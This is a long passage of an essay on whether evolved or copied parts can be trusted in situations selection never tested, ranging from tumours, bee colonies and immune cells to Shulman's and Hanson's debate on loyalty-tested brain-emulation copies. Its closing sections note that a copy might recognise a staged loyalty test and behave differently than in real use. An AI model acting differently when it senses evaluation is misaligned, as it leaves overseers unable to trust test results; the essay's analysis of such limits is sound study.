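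The tumour itself faces a sudden change when treatment starts. In *Evolutionary rescue*, Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014) point out that conservationists hope evolution will rescue a threatened population, while doctors treating an infection hope it won't. Doctors treating cancer also hope it won't. If one cell in 10 million resists a drug, a tumour of a billion cells contains about 100 resistant cells before the first dose. If doctors give two drugs at once, and resistance to each requires a separate, equally rare mutation, the chance that any cell resists both is about 1 in 100,000. Real tumours are often harder to treat, partly because a single change can protect a cell from several drugs.

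### Direction, predictability and the return of old conditions

The effect of environmental change can depend on its direction as well as its speed. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that a population copes best when the optimum moves in a direction in which its members already vary a great deal. Colonies might differ widely in how much brood their workers remove but very little in how well the workers tell infested brood from healthy brood. If the heritable variance in telling them apart were 0.03, the critical rate for that ability would be 0.003, a tenth of the rate for removal. Selection for removing infested brood might then increase the removal of healthy brood too, because colonies vary mainly in how much brood they remove.

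A change that slows down is less dangerous than one that continues at a constant speed. According to *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020), the loss of fitness from lagging behind eventually disappears if the distance the optimum has moved grows less than proportionally with time. A change that keeps accelerating will eventually exceed any critical rate.

Evolution can be counterproductive when the environment changes randomly. If wet and dry years follow each other unpredictably, selection in a wet year favours traits that may be harmful the next year. Bürger and Krall give a condition, due to Brian Charlesworth, for when heritable variation helps a population in such an environment. With *V* = 20 and no correlation between successive generations' optima, heritable variation helps only if the optimum's standard deviation is more than 6.3. If the correlation is 0.9,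 a standard deviation of about 1.5 is enough, because traits selected in one generation are then likely to suit the next.

Regular cycles show most clearly that speed alone does not determine whether a population survives. Suppose the optimum in the earlier example swings 2 standard deviations to either side of its average and completes a cycle every ten generations. It moves by 0.8 standard deviations per generation on average, nearly 27 times the critical rate for steady change. By Bürger and Krall's formula, the population's growth falls only from 0.1 to about 0.05, so it can survive. Its average trait hardly changes, and colonies with an intermediate trait do tolerably well throughout the cycle.

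Old conditions may also return after a much longer absence. Suppose workers have a useful response to a disease that has died out, and mutation disables one in 100,000 copies of the gene for this response each generation. If keeping the gene is harmless and drift is weak, about 1% of the copies will have stopped working after 1,000 generations, and about 63% after 100,000. Most colonies could still be able to respond if the disease came back after a few thousand years, although none would have encountered it before. If the response is harmful while the disease is absent, for example because workers sometimes remove healthy brood by mistake, selection will get rid of it much sooner.

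## Can selection prepare parts for situations it has never tested?

When a tissue runs short of oxygen, its cells release a protein, VEGF, that makes nearby blood vessels sprout towards them. Genes therefore don't have to specify the position of every capillary. If a baby has an extra finger, blood vessels grow into it, although selection never tested how to supply that finger.

The strongest biological objection to step 4 of the argument is that selection, though it acts only through situations that occur, can favour a general way of responding that also works in situations that have never occurred. A general response can also go wrong. When tumour cells run short of oxygen, they release VEGF, which brings them a blood supply, because the vessels respond to a lack of oxygen whether or not the body needs the tissue.

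### Plasticity

Plasticity lets one genotype produce different traits in response to cues. For example, honeybee workers might remove brood more readily when more of the larvae smell of disease. If disease became more common, colonies would remove more brood right away, before selection had acted.

Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, added plasticity to the moving-optimum model. Let *s* be the share of the optimum's movement that plasticity covers. If the optimum rises by *k* units per generation, plasticity raises the trait by *sk*, and genetic change has to supply the remaining (1 − *s*)*k*. The lag settles at (1 − *s*)*kV*/*G*, so for *s* below 1

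critical *k* = *G*√(2*r*/*V*) / (1 − *s*)

The example population could sustain 0.03 standard deviations per generation without plasticity. If plasticity covers half of the optimum's movement, the critical rate doubles to 0.06, and at 90%, it rises to 0.3. But a cue can mislead. Suppose a new pesticide spreads along with the disease and dulls the workers' sense of smell, so they remove less brood when they should remove more. If *s* is −0.5, the critical rate falls to 0.02, and the colonies would do better with no plasticity.

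Workers can also overreact. If plasticity moves the trait 1.5 times as far as the optimum moves, selection has to undo the excess, and the critical rate is only 0.06. Plasticity may also use up resources. If covering half of the optimum's movement lowered the population's maximum growth rate, *r*, from 0.1 to 0.025, the critical rate would fall back to 0.03. Chevin and colleagues cite a review that found such effects to be widespread but weak.

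A part should respond more strongly to a more reliable cue. Suppose the cue and the optimum each vary between generations with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best response is then 0.9 units of trait per unit of cue, which makes the average squared mismatch between trait and optimum 81% smaller than it would be with no response. If the correlation later drops to 0.2, the same response makes the average squared mismatch 45% larger than it would be with no response.

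Over time, selection can weaken a response to an unreliable cue. *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments* describes an experiment that exposed populations of a salt-tolerant microalga to fluctuating salinity for about 500 generations. The populations evolved lower plasticity where the fluctuations were harder to predict. But when a cue has only just become unreliable, a population still has its old, strong response.

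Great tits show how a useful response can fall short. They lay earlier in warm springs, which helps them raise their chicks when caterpillars are most abundant. But they have to lay weeks before that peak, so they rely on temperatures that only partly predict it. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a study in which Gienapp and colleagues projected that warming would open a gap between a Dutch population's laying dates and the best dates, even with this adjustment. Under even a mild climate scenario, the change that the adjustment didn't cover was close to the fastest the population could sustain.

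The formula also assumes that a given change in the environment always produces the same change in the trait. Chevin and colleagues warn that this may not hold in extreme conditions. The response may reach a physiological limit, or, if the conditions are so rare that selection has hardly shaped it, it may take almost any form.

Suppose the optimum moves at 0.05 standard deviations per generation and plasticity covers half of this, but can shift the trait by at most 2 standard deviations. For the first 80 generations, genetic change has to supply only 0.025 per generation, which the population can sustain. Plasticity weakens selection on the trait during this time, so the genes change only half as much as they would without plasticity. Then plasticity reaches its limit and genetic change has to supply the full 0.05. About 32 generations later, the population starts to shrink.

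Plasticity also matters when the speed of change varies. In a model from *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change* (Greenspoon and Spencer, 2021), both accelerating and slowing change raised the risk of extinction compared with steady change at the same average speed, unless plasticity was strong or useful genetic variation was plentiful. Slowing change can be more dangerous than steady change because it has to start faster to reach the same average speed.

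### Bet-hedging

If no cue predicts what is coming, a parent can produce several types of offspring, so that whatever happens, some of them are suited to it. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Kopp and Matuszewski note that a fluctuating environment can select for plasticity if there is a reliable cue, and for bet-hedging if there is none.

A hypothetical plant makes two types of seed. One type triples in number in a wet year and dies in a dry year, while the other does the opposite. Each year has a 70% chance of being wet, regardless of the weather in previous years. A lineage that makes only wet-year seeds does best in most years, but the first dry year wipes it out.

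A lineage that makes 70% wet-year seeds grows 2.1-fold in a wet year and shrinks to 90% of its size in a dry one. Over seven wet years and three dry ones, it grows about 131-fold, or 1.63-fold a year. This is the best possible split for these odds. The table shows how this and other splits perform if the odds reverse.

| Share of wet-year seeds | Yearly growth when 70% of years are wet | Yearly growth when 30% of years are wet |
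|---|---|---|
| 100% | Extinct at the first dry year | Extinct at the first dry year |
| 90% | 1.40-fold | 0.58-fold |
| 70% | 1.63-fold | 1.16-fold |
| 50% | 1.50-fold | 1.50-fold |

A lineage with the 70% split would still grow after the reversal, but more slowly, and would shrink only if fewer than about 12% of years were wet. A more one-sided history leaves a lineage less prepared. If 99% of past years were wet, the best split was 99% wet-year seeds. A lineage with that split would shrink to about 3% of its previous size each year if the odds reversed.

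A lineage with an even split would be safest against an unknown change in the odds, because it grows 1.5-fold every year, wet or dry. But while 70% of years are wet, selection favours lineages with the 70% split because they grow faster.

A third kind of year, such as one with a severe frost, may kill both types of seed. A lineage could make 1% of its seeds frost-proof, but it would grow 1% less in every year without a severe frost. After 1,000 such years, an otherwise identical lineage without frost-proof seeds would outnumber it by more than 20,000 to one. Selection therefore tends to remove protection against very rare events, even fatal ones.

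Bet-hedging can still protect against some new dangers. In many bacterial populations, a small fraction of cells are dormant at any time. Dormant cells often survive antibiotics, including synthetic ones that no bacterium met before the twentieth century, because many of these drugs kill by disrupting processes that dormant cells have largely shut down. Like some older dangers, the drugs mainly threaten growing cells.

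A single whole can also benefit from varied parts. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so the workers in a colony differ genetically, and some start fanning their wings to cool the nest at lower temperatures than others. In 2004 Julia Jones and colleagues reported that genetically diverse colonies kept their brood at a steadier temperature than uniform ones. The workers whose responses suit the day can do more of the work, so the colony can benefit from this variety without losing descendants in every bad year.

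### How immune cells learn

The immune system produces far more variety than a bee colony, and it multiplies the parts that turn out to be useful. Each developing T cell or B cell assembles the gene for its receptor by joining segments of DNA more or less at random, adding or removing a few letters at the joins. A person probably has more than 100 million different T-cell receptors, although the human genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

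Most of these receptors would be useless or dangerous. As T cells mature in the thymus, an organ above the heart, the body removes those that cannot bind its own HLA molecules and most of those that react strongly to them. Only a small minority leave the thymus.

When a new virus infects the body, a few T cells will probably have receptors that fit fragments of its proteins. To activate, these cells usually need to bind a fragment and also receive a second signal, which other immune cells give after detecting signs of infection or damage. The T cells then divide several times a day. At three divisions a day, one cell could have about two million descendants after a week, though real responses are usually smaller.

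B cells, which produce antibodies, improve during an infection. In the lymph nodes, the antibody genes of activated B cells mutate roughly a million times faster than other genes normally do. The B cells that bind the microbe best get more help from T cells and are more likely to survive, so the antibodies bind more tightly over several weeks. Some of the successful cells remain as memory cells and respond faster if the microbe returns.

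The immune system responds to a new microbe within weeks, by natural selection among cells, and it can handle molecules that no ancestor met. From about 1917, Karl Landsteiner attached synthetic chemicals to proteins and injected them into rabbits, which made antibodies that could distinguish between closely related chemicals. Selection among rabbits could not have tested a response to each chemical, but it had tested the process that generates receptors, removes dangerous ones and multiplies those that bind something foreign.

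The process works only under conditions like those in which selection among bodies tested it, where foreign molecules that arrived with tissue damage usually came from something harmful. Immune cells attack a transplanted kidney because its foreign molecules arrive with tissue damage from the surgery, even though the kidney is harmless. Vaccine makers use the same association. A purified protein from a microbe often provokes little response, so they add an ingredient, such as an aluminium salt, that triggers danger signals.

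When a microbe resembles the body's own tissue, the immune response to it can damage that tissue too. After some streptococcal throat infections, antibodies and T cells that recognise the bacteria also attack the heart, which leads to rheumatic fever. The immune response also needs time. Tetanus toxin can kill in amounts too small to provoke useful immunity, so even people who have recovered from tetanus need vaccination. HIV, which spread among humans only in the twentieth century, infects and destroys the CD4 T cells that coordinate the response.

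Selection among cells is also risky for the body, because competition among parts leads to cancer. Immune cells have to multiply quickly, and B cells mutate their own genes while they do so. Many lymphomas develop from B cells that have gone through this process. Selection among immune cells helps the body deal with coverage failure but raises the risk of conflict failure.

### Fast learning under slow selection

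The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives a general account of systems like this one, in which a slow outer process selects on real results, such as death, and a fast inner process learns much more from each experience but may optimize for the wrong goal. The outer process can correct the inner one only by eliminating systems whose learning went badly wrong.

The outer process is slow because it gets so little information. The essay's analogy is a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, so the owner can't tell which of countless decisions mattered. Similarly, a body's death doesn't show which of its cells' responses was to blame. Finding that out takes comparisons among many bodies over many generations. An immune cell gets feedback within days, but only about binding, which is a stand-in for the body's survival.

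Experiments show that selection has also shaped which cues animals learn from. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded with each lick. Rats that then fell ill later avoided the flavour but still drank when the lights and noise were present. Rats that were given electric shocks later avoided the lights and noise but not the flavour. This makes sense if food often made the rats' ancestors sick, while sights and sounds more often accompanied injuries from outside.

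In some of these trials the illness came from X-rays, so the rats had learned to avoid harmless water. Chemotherapy can mislead people in the same way. Ilene Bernstein reported in 1978 that children who ate an unfamiliar ice cream before nausea-inducing chemotherapy were later much less likely to choose it than children in the comparison groups. The children learned quickly in a situation new to their species, but they wrongly associated the ice cream with their nausea because selection had shaped this kind of learning when sickness usually came from bad food.

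### Readiness for new combinations

Selection may also prepare a population by making useful mutations more likely. Its members still respond badly to a new situation, but their descendants adapt sooner. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested this idea with simulated logic circuits that had four on-or-off inputs and one output. One goal was to switch the output on if exactly one of the inputs *x* and *y* was on, or exactly one of *w* and *z*. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 input combinations for which it gave the correct output.

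Some populations evolved towards a single goal throughout. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations, but each goal combined similar sub-problems in a new way. For example, "exactly one of *x* and *y*" might become "both or neither of *x* and *y*". Within a few thousand generations, when an earlier goal returned, the populations with changing goals could often meet it in a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. The populations with a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations when their goal changed.

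Parter and colleagues then mixed circuits from the two histories in equal numbers and gave them goals that neither group had evolved under. When the goal combined familiar sub-problems in a new way, descendants of the circuits that had evolved under changing goals took over in about 75% of the runs. When one of the sub-problems was itself new, they took over in about 70%. When the goal was chosen at random and had no such structure, the two groups took over equally often.

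Simulated RNA molecules, which had to fold into particular shapes, gave weaker results. Molecules that had evolved under changing goals did better in 68% of the runs in which familiar elements appeared in a new combination, but had no clear advantage when one element was entirely new.

The populations with changing goals had this advantage even though they were less genetically diverse. Their circuits had become modular, so one mutation could change how a circuit handled one sub-problem without disturbing the rest. *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems* (Mayer, Sotto and Garcke, 2022) also identifies modularity as one of six features that promote flexibility at every level of biological organisation.

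Modular circuits used more components than the best circuits for any one goal. When Parter and colleagues kept the goal constant and slightly favoured smaller circuits, the circuits' readiness to change declined sharply within a few tens of generations. A long stable period could therefore leave a population less able to adapt to the next change.

Bacteria can evolve a readiness for returning conditions, similar to the circuits' readiness for returning goals. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, Barnett and colleagues forced populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to alternate between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short repeated DNA sequence in a regulatory gene that mutated very easily and worked as a reversible switch. The switch prepared the bacteria for two states they had already met, but the experiment gives no reason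 to expect it to help with a third.

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found a related difference in populations of self-copying computer programs. Evolved changes in the effects mutations tended to have helped the programs adapt quickly to environments from their past, while higher mutation rates helped them adapt to entirely new ones. However, a higher mutation rate doesn't steer mutations toward useful changes, and it produces more harmful ones.

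### Learning too much from the past

A population can become too closely fitted to its own history. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting when a program memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) looked for the same effect in simulated networks of genes that control one another's activity. The networks produced insect-like forms made of four parts, such as wings and antennae, each with two possible states. They evolved in three environments, each of which favoured one form from a family of eight.

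How much the networks learned depended on how often the environment switched:

| Generations between switches | Forms the networks tended to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise form, which matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three past targets and, less often, three new forms from the family |
| 2 million | Two of the three targets |
| 4 million | Only the first target |

No speed of switching led to networks that could produce the whole family. At moderate speeds, the networks first got better at producing both past and new members of the family. Later they kept improving on the past ones but got worse at the new ones.

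Random noise in the targets delayed this loss. A fitness penalty for each connection between genes prevented it, and the networks could then produce all eight forms after selection on only three. The penalty removed connections between parts of the insect, such as those linking certain wings to certain antennae, that reflected only chance pairings in the three targets. But if the penalty was too high, the networks learned nothing.

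Selection in this simulation had no foresight, but it produced the ability to generalise because it favoured simpler networks. This worked because the four parts of the insect were independent in every environment. If certain wings had been useful only with certain antennae, removing the connections between them would have lost important information about which ones work together.

In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) asked what happens if the environment's rules keep changing. In their model, each type of organism has a fixed formula that turns cues into responses, and the environment has its own formula, which determines the best response. A type's complexity is the number of adjustable values in its formula. The simulations start with 2,000 types at each level of complexity, which then undergo selection.

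While the environment's formula stays the same, the types that come to dominate are usually about as complex as the formula. The best performer in any one generation tends to be more complex, but it often succeeds because of chance details of that generation and does worse in the next.

Simple types have the advantage just after the formula changes. In the basic version of the model, each adjustable value, in both organisms and environment, is a random number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A type that ignores a feature gives it a value of 0, so its average squared error for that feature after a change is 1. The average is 2 for a type whose value suited the old formula, because that value and the new correct one vary independently. More complex types win later, once selection has picked out the few whose values happen to be right.

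If the formula changes again before this happens, the simple types keep winning, so repeated rapid change favours types that are simpler than their environment. They are too simple to respond very well to any environment, but they avoid the large errors of types that fit the previous environment.

The circuits of Parter and colleagues became better at adapting when their goals changed often, which seems to conflict with this result. But successive goals in that experiment shared their structure, whereas successive environments in Rappeport and Nitzan's model are unrelated. Their model also has no mutation, so nothing like the modular circuits could evolve, and its organisms cannot sense which set of rules currently applies. Rappeport and Nitzan acknowledge that a reliable signal of the current rules could favour more complex organisms that use it.

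### What has to stay the same

Plasticity works in a new situation if the cue still predicts the best response and the part can adjust far enough. Bet-hedging works only if the new conditions suit at least one existing type often enough. Immune cells can learn to fight a new threat if it carries molecules that the body lacks and leaves them time to multiply. A population that is ready for new combinations can adapt only if the new problems are made largely of old sub-problems and enough members survive for the population to evolve. A simple response works as long as the features it ignores remain unimportant.

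Step 4 is therefore too strong if a "tested situation" has to match a past one in every detail. Selection tests a relation, such as the one between a smell and a disease. A situation can be new in almost every respect and still count as tested for a particular response if the relation behind that response still holds.

Researchers can still specify the relation in advance. Someone who knew only the rules governing immune cells could have predicted that Landsteiner's rabbits would make antibodies to synthetic chemicals and that a patient would reject a stranger's kidney.

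On this reading of step 4, step 5 has to show that rapid change breaks the relations that parts depend on, because an environment can produce new situations quickly without breaking them. Influenza viruses change their surface proteins every few years, and most people's immune cells can still learn to recognise the new versions. A single kidney transplant disrupts the relation between foreign molecules and danger more than decades of new influenza strains do.

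Parts usually cannot detect when a relation no longer holds. T cells that attack a transplanted kidney receive no signal that the patient needs it. A rat, by contrast, will gradually lose its aversion to the flavoured water if it drinks it again without falling ill, because it experiences the results itself.

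## Can understanding or deliberate testing replace a selection history?

Suppose molecules in a dish came together by chance and formed an exact duplicate of one of a person's blood-forming cells. The duplicate would have the same p53 as the original, so it would kill itself at the same level of DNA damage. If a doctor injected it into the person's bone marrow, it would protect the body as well as the original does, although it has no ancestors.

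A selection history is therefore not logically necessary for good behaviour. But it might be part of what it means to serve a whole, the only realistic cause of well-behaved parts, or the only good reason to trust them. Whether understanding or testing can replace it depends on which of these is true.

### A duplicate formed by chance

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that the sounds it makes mean nothing until it has interacted with the world itself.

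Ruth Millikan had described a similar double in 1984, but she was more interested in its lack of evolutionary history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a historical account of function, roughly that an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain job and exists because they did it. On this account, pumping blood is the function of a person's heart but not of the apparent heart in an accidental double. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defends a similar account based on natural selection.

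Many people think the double's heart obviously has a function. Millikan replies that the heart is like fool's gold, which resembles gold closely enough to deceive people. She offers her definition as a theory of what functions are, as chemists do when they define water as H₂O, and she doesn't think imaginary cases can refute this kind of definition. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau also denies that Swampman is a problem for similar theories of the content of thoughts.

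Other philosophers define functions without selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes organisational accounts, on which a heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping maintains the body, which keeps the heart alive. The double's heart would meet this condition.

The argument about parts and wholes doesn't depend on who is right. If serving a body requires a selection history by definition, the duplicate cell doesn't serve the body, but it will still kill itself when its DNA is badly damaged. Anyone who relies on a part needs to know what it will do, whether or not they call that serving the whole.

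The case for selection as a cause is much stronger. Millikan points out that nothing nearly as complex and well suited to its own survival as a human double has ever existed without the right kind of history. The p53 protein alone is a chain of 393 amino acids, and the 20 kinds of amino acid can form about 10⁵¹¹ different chains of that length. Many other chains might do the same job, but random assembly would still be extremely unlikely to produce one.

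However, the history can be indirect. In Millikan's theory, an item can derive its function from whatever produced it. If brains evolved to produce useful plans, a surgeon's plan for removing a tumour has a function even if nobody has tried that plan before. Philosophers disagree about how much this idea can explain. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses the objection that it can't account for evolutionarily new ideas such as democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an alternative from Justin Garson, in which a trait can gain a new function because an organism retained it over other traits during its own lifetime. On both views, the surgeon's brain needs an evolutionary history, but that history doesn't have to include removing tumours.

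A selection history can also give people grounds for trust. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) explains that a student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection weeds out many harmful changes. Swampman has no such connection to other humans. If we expect it to salivate at the smell of food, we do so because we know that it has the same inner structure as Davidson and that Davidson salivates.

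Knowledge of a part's structure can therefore justify trust in it when its history can't. Someone who found the duplicate cell in a dish without knowing what it was would have to examine or test it. Even a cell's real history justifies trust only in situations already tested. A T cell with a real history would attack a donated kidney, just as a chance duplicate of it would.

### An agent devoted to the whole

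In the discussion under Phil Goetz's post *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity*, one reader asked whether pure collectivists, who care nothing for themselves, would serve a collective goal best. The reader suggested that a collectivist could adopt selfish behaviour if it turned out to help the group more.

Logically, a collectivist that has all the options an individualist has, and knows how well each would serve the group, will never make a worse choice for the group than the individualist does. It also doesn't need a tested response to a new situation, because it can work out what would help. This is a direct objection to the argument that parts need a selection history, but it requires the agent to know a great deal.

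An agent that relies on understanding has to predict the distant effects of its actions, and comparing many options makes errors more dangerous. Suppose a familiar response is worth 1 unit to the group, and ten untested alternatives are worth nothing. If the agent's estimates of the alternatives have errors with a standard deviation of 1, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will look better than the familiar response. The agent could require a larger apparent advantage before switching, but it would then need a good estimate of its own errors, which is hard to get in a new situation.

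The agent also has to know what the other parts are doing. Suppose radiation damages 1,000 blood-forming cells, and the body will die unless at least 200 of them live. If every cell were devoted to the body and reasoned in the same way from the same information, they might all choose to die or all choose to live. They could do better by choosing at random, each with a 25% chance of living. About 250 would then live, and almost never fewer than 200. But a cell would adopt this rule only if it knew how many others had been damaged. If each believed that only a few were damaged, they would all kill themselves and the body would die.

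An agent can also be wrong about its own motives. Goetz wrote that a person who reasons their way to a different balance between self and group is acting against their psychology. A reader replied that if people can do this, their psychology must allow it. The reader is right that people can change how they act, but they may be wrong about why they do it. A general who thinks the country needs a larger army may want to command one, and may not be able to tell that this is the motive.

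Another reader imagined an intelligent queen who gives each type of sterile worker whatever genes are useful. The workers would cooperate even if they shared few genes, because their genes could last only by helping the queen reproduce. She could also prepare workers for a new danger without waiting for colonies to die of it. She would prevent conflict failure, but coverage failure would remain wherever she didn't know which genes would help.

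### Foresight

Stewart (2000), in *Evolution's Arrow*, argues that foresight can replace much of evolution's trial and error. He compares evolution without foresight to driving blindfolded through heavy traffic, and thinks the lack of foresight is especially harmful when the future is complex or changes quickly.

Genetic evolution can test a change only when an organism reproduces, and most random changes to a complex organism do harm. Learning allows trials during a single life, and communication lets others use the results. The next step in Stewart's account is mental modelling, in which a person imagines several actions, predicts their effects and carries out only the one that seems best. As people accumulate knowledge over generations, their models can cover longer periods and larger areas. Eventually they can model evolution itself and see that their own motives and values are products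 of past selection.

The history of kidney transplants supports much of this. Selection would have needed many generations to make human T cells tolerate donated kidneys, if it could have done so at all, whereas surgeons solved much of the problem in about 30 years. They had some understanding of rejection but also needed trials to learn which drugs worked best. One reader discussing Goetz's post made the general point that the variation needed for a search can come from laboratory experiments instead of the genes of living agents.

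Understanding can also extend the results of tests to new places. In 1969, engineers landed two astronauts on the Moon in a type of craft that had never landed there. They had tested its engines and other systems elsewhere, and they knew that the same laws of mechanics applied on the Moon.

Stewart makes the more ambitious claim that evolution moves towards cooperation on ever larger scales and that people can use this direction to plan their future. He acknowledges that most evolutionary thinkers disagree. Stephen Jay Gould, for example, argued that selection only adapts populations to local conditions, which may later change direction. If Gould was right, planners have to rely on narrower regularities, and some of these will fail. For example, someone who expects winters to keep getting colder because the last ten did will be badly prepared for a warm one.

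A mental model, like an evolved response, works in a new situation only if the relations it depends on still hold. But a person, unlike a T cell, can notice that a forecast was wrong and revise the model. This advantage is smaller when the results take decades to appear or when the first mistake is fatal.

### Copies of one tested mind

People could test a mind much more thoroughly if they could copy it. This might be possible with emulations, which are software models that reliably mimic the behaviour of human brains, but nobody has yet built one. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms of related emulations, whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

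In his proposal, every copy made from one saved state of a mind begins with the same motives and loyalties. Testers could put some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly. If the copies proved loyal, the superorganism could use the same saved state to produce any number of workers. Each copy would agree to be deleted after a short time, before its experiences could change its values, and a fresh copy would replace it.

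The method would also make emulations more productive. People's performance varies with tiredness and boredom, so the superorganism could save a mind at its best and copy that state for every short task. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. If a task required more learning, the superorganism could save the mind again after it had learned and copy that state.

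It could also give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of training, keep the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest. This would give the superorganism's parts a selection history much faster than selection among bodies could, but somebody would have chosen the situations and the criteria. Selecting for the wrong thing could do harm, as selecting for low numbers did to Wade's flour beetles.

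Shulman gives reasons why an emulation might accept deletion. Some people believe that a person survives as long as their psychology continues, so for them being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey of philosophers that he cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier might accept death. Unlike a worker bee's sacrifice, these sacrifices would rest on beliefs and values that the emulation could explain.

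### Hanson's replies

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that sharing values would be so easy. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), he suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small, unchanging file that every part of a superorganism could use. Hanson thinks it is far from obvious that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind. When parts adapt to different local circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort.

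One reader answered that the parts would share what they learned, because information spreads easily and quickly, and so would not evolve independently. Hanson replied that he meant only that nobody could perfectly predict one part by looking at the others. The reader thought this standard too strict, since he couldn't perfectly predict one of his own cells either. He added that a large whole could tolerate a few disloyal parts if they were too weak to threaten it.

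Shulman's proposal to delete a copy and start again from the saved state works even if values and knowledge are inseparable, as Hanson suspects, because it restores the whole mind. But if the superorganism wants to keep something a copy has learned, it can't be sure of keeping the knowledge without also keeping a change in values.

Hanson also warned that relying on a single version would reduce innovation. If different copies learned to be lawyers, engineers and doctors, there might be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all three sets of skills. The copy with the best average performance might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

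A commenter on Hanson's post suggested that emulations could differ in most of their values as long as they all put the superorganism's needs, as its leaders defined them, above their own lives. This would allow specialists, but testers would have to check the loyalty of each kind separately. The leaders would also have to know what the superorganism needed, because loyal workers would carry out their mistakes.

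Hanson also argued that evolution has long favored human minds that fit into loyal teams, so increasing loyalty further would probably impair something else, such as mental agility. This objection is less convincing because human groups have always contained people competing to reproduce, so selection may have left people less loyal than would be best for their teams.

Hanson's point about coordination is stronger. Even agents with identical values can coordinate badly, as the devoted blood-forming cells did. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman expected, without devotion. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it could no longer pay its costs. Hanson accepted that workers doing similar jobs would often be copies of one highly trained emulation, which would help them coordinate a little better, but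 he saw no particular reason to expect the same on larger scales.

### What a successful test proves

Suppose a copy fails in a share *p* of the situations it meets. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 3,000, the chance of passing every trial is about 5%. A copy with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. If no copy fails in 3,000 trials, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For large *n*, this limit is roughly 3/*n*.

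| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day at that limit, if copies make a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The trials have to be independent. Putting 3,000 identical copies through the same staged emergency may amount to only one trial, since they may all respond identically. After testing, a failure rate of 0.1% might mean that a few copies fail every day, or that none fail for years and then all fail in the same new situation. A honeybee colony has some protection against simultaneous failures because its workers differ.

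The limit also applies only if the situations in the trials come from the same mix as the ones the copies will meet later. Suppose a copy always fails in a situation that makes up one in 10,000 of that mix. There is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 trials will include it. If the world changes and this situation becomes one in 20, the copy's failure rate will rise to at least 5%, even though its mind has not changed since the tests.

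Deliberate testing still has a big advantage over natural selection, which can hardly act on responses to very rare situations. Testers can stage a rare situation thousands of times, or one that has never happened, but they have to think of it first. If a situation can vary in 30 yes-or-no features, 3,000 trials can cover at most about 0.0003% of the combinations. Testers who understand which features matter can choose their trials much better, so testing works best combined with understanding.

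Staged situations also have to be convincing. Each fresh copy would have no memory of earlier tests, but it might still notice that a scene was artificial and behave differently than it would in a real emergency. Loyalty tests also mainly reveal what a copy is trying to do, and can't show whether its decisions will benefit the superorganism ten years later. Running the software faster doesn't shorten that wait, because the rest of the world doesn't speed up.

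### Loyal but out of date

A copy of a mind saved in January doesn't know what happened in February. Suppose each copy exists for eight hours and needs a 15-minute briefing for every month since its state was saved. After a year, the briefing takes three of a new copy's eight hours, and after 32 months it takes all eight, leaving no time for work.

The superorganism can save a new state from a copy that has learned what happened, but that state hasn't passed the tests the old one did. The copy's loyalties may have changed along with its knowledge, so the testers should run the trials again. Saving new states often therefore means more testing, while saving them rarely leaves the superorganism with a well-tested mind whose knowledge of its surroundings is increasingly out of date.

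Suppose the superorganism uses 1,000 copies a month, which work a total of 8,000 hours, and each new state has to pass 3,000 one-hour trials. Briefings and tests together take the least time if it replaces the saved state about every five months. They then take time equal to about 15% of the copies' working hours. If the world changes twice as fast, so that each month of change requires a 30-minute briefing, the best interval is about three and a half months and the percentage rises to about 22%. At four times the original speed, it is about 31%.

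In this example, tested copies take more effort to produce when change is faster, but there is no critical rate at which the method suddenly stops working. This generously assumes that the testers always know which new situations to include. If they keep repeating the same 3,000 trials while the world changes, the new copies will pass, but the results will become a less and less reliable guide to how the copies behave in use.

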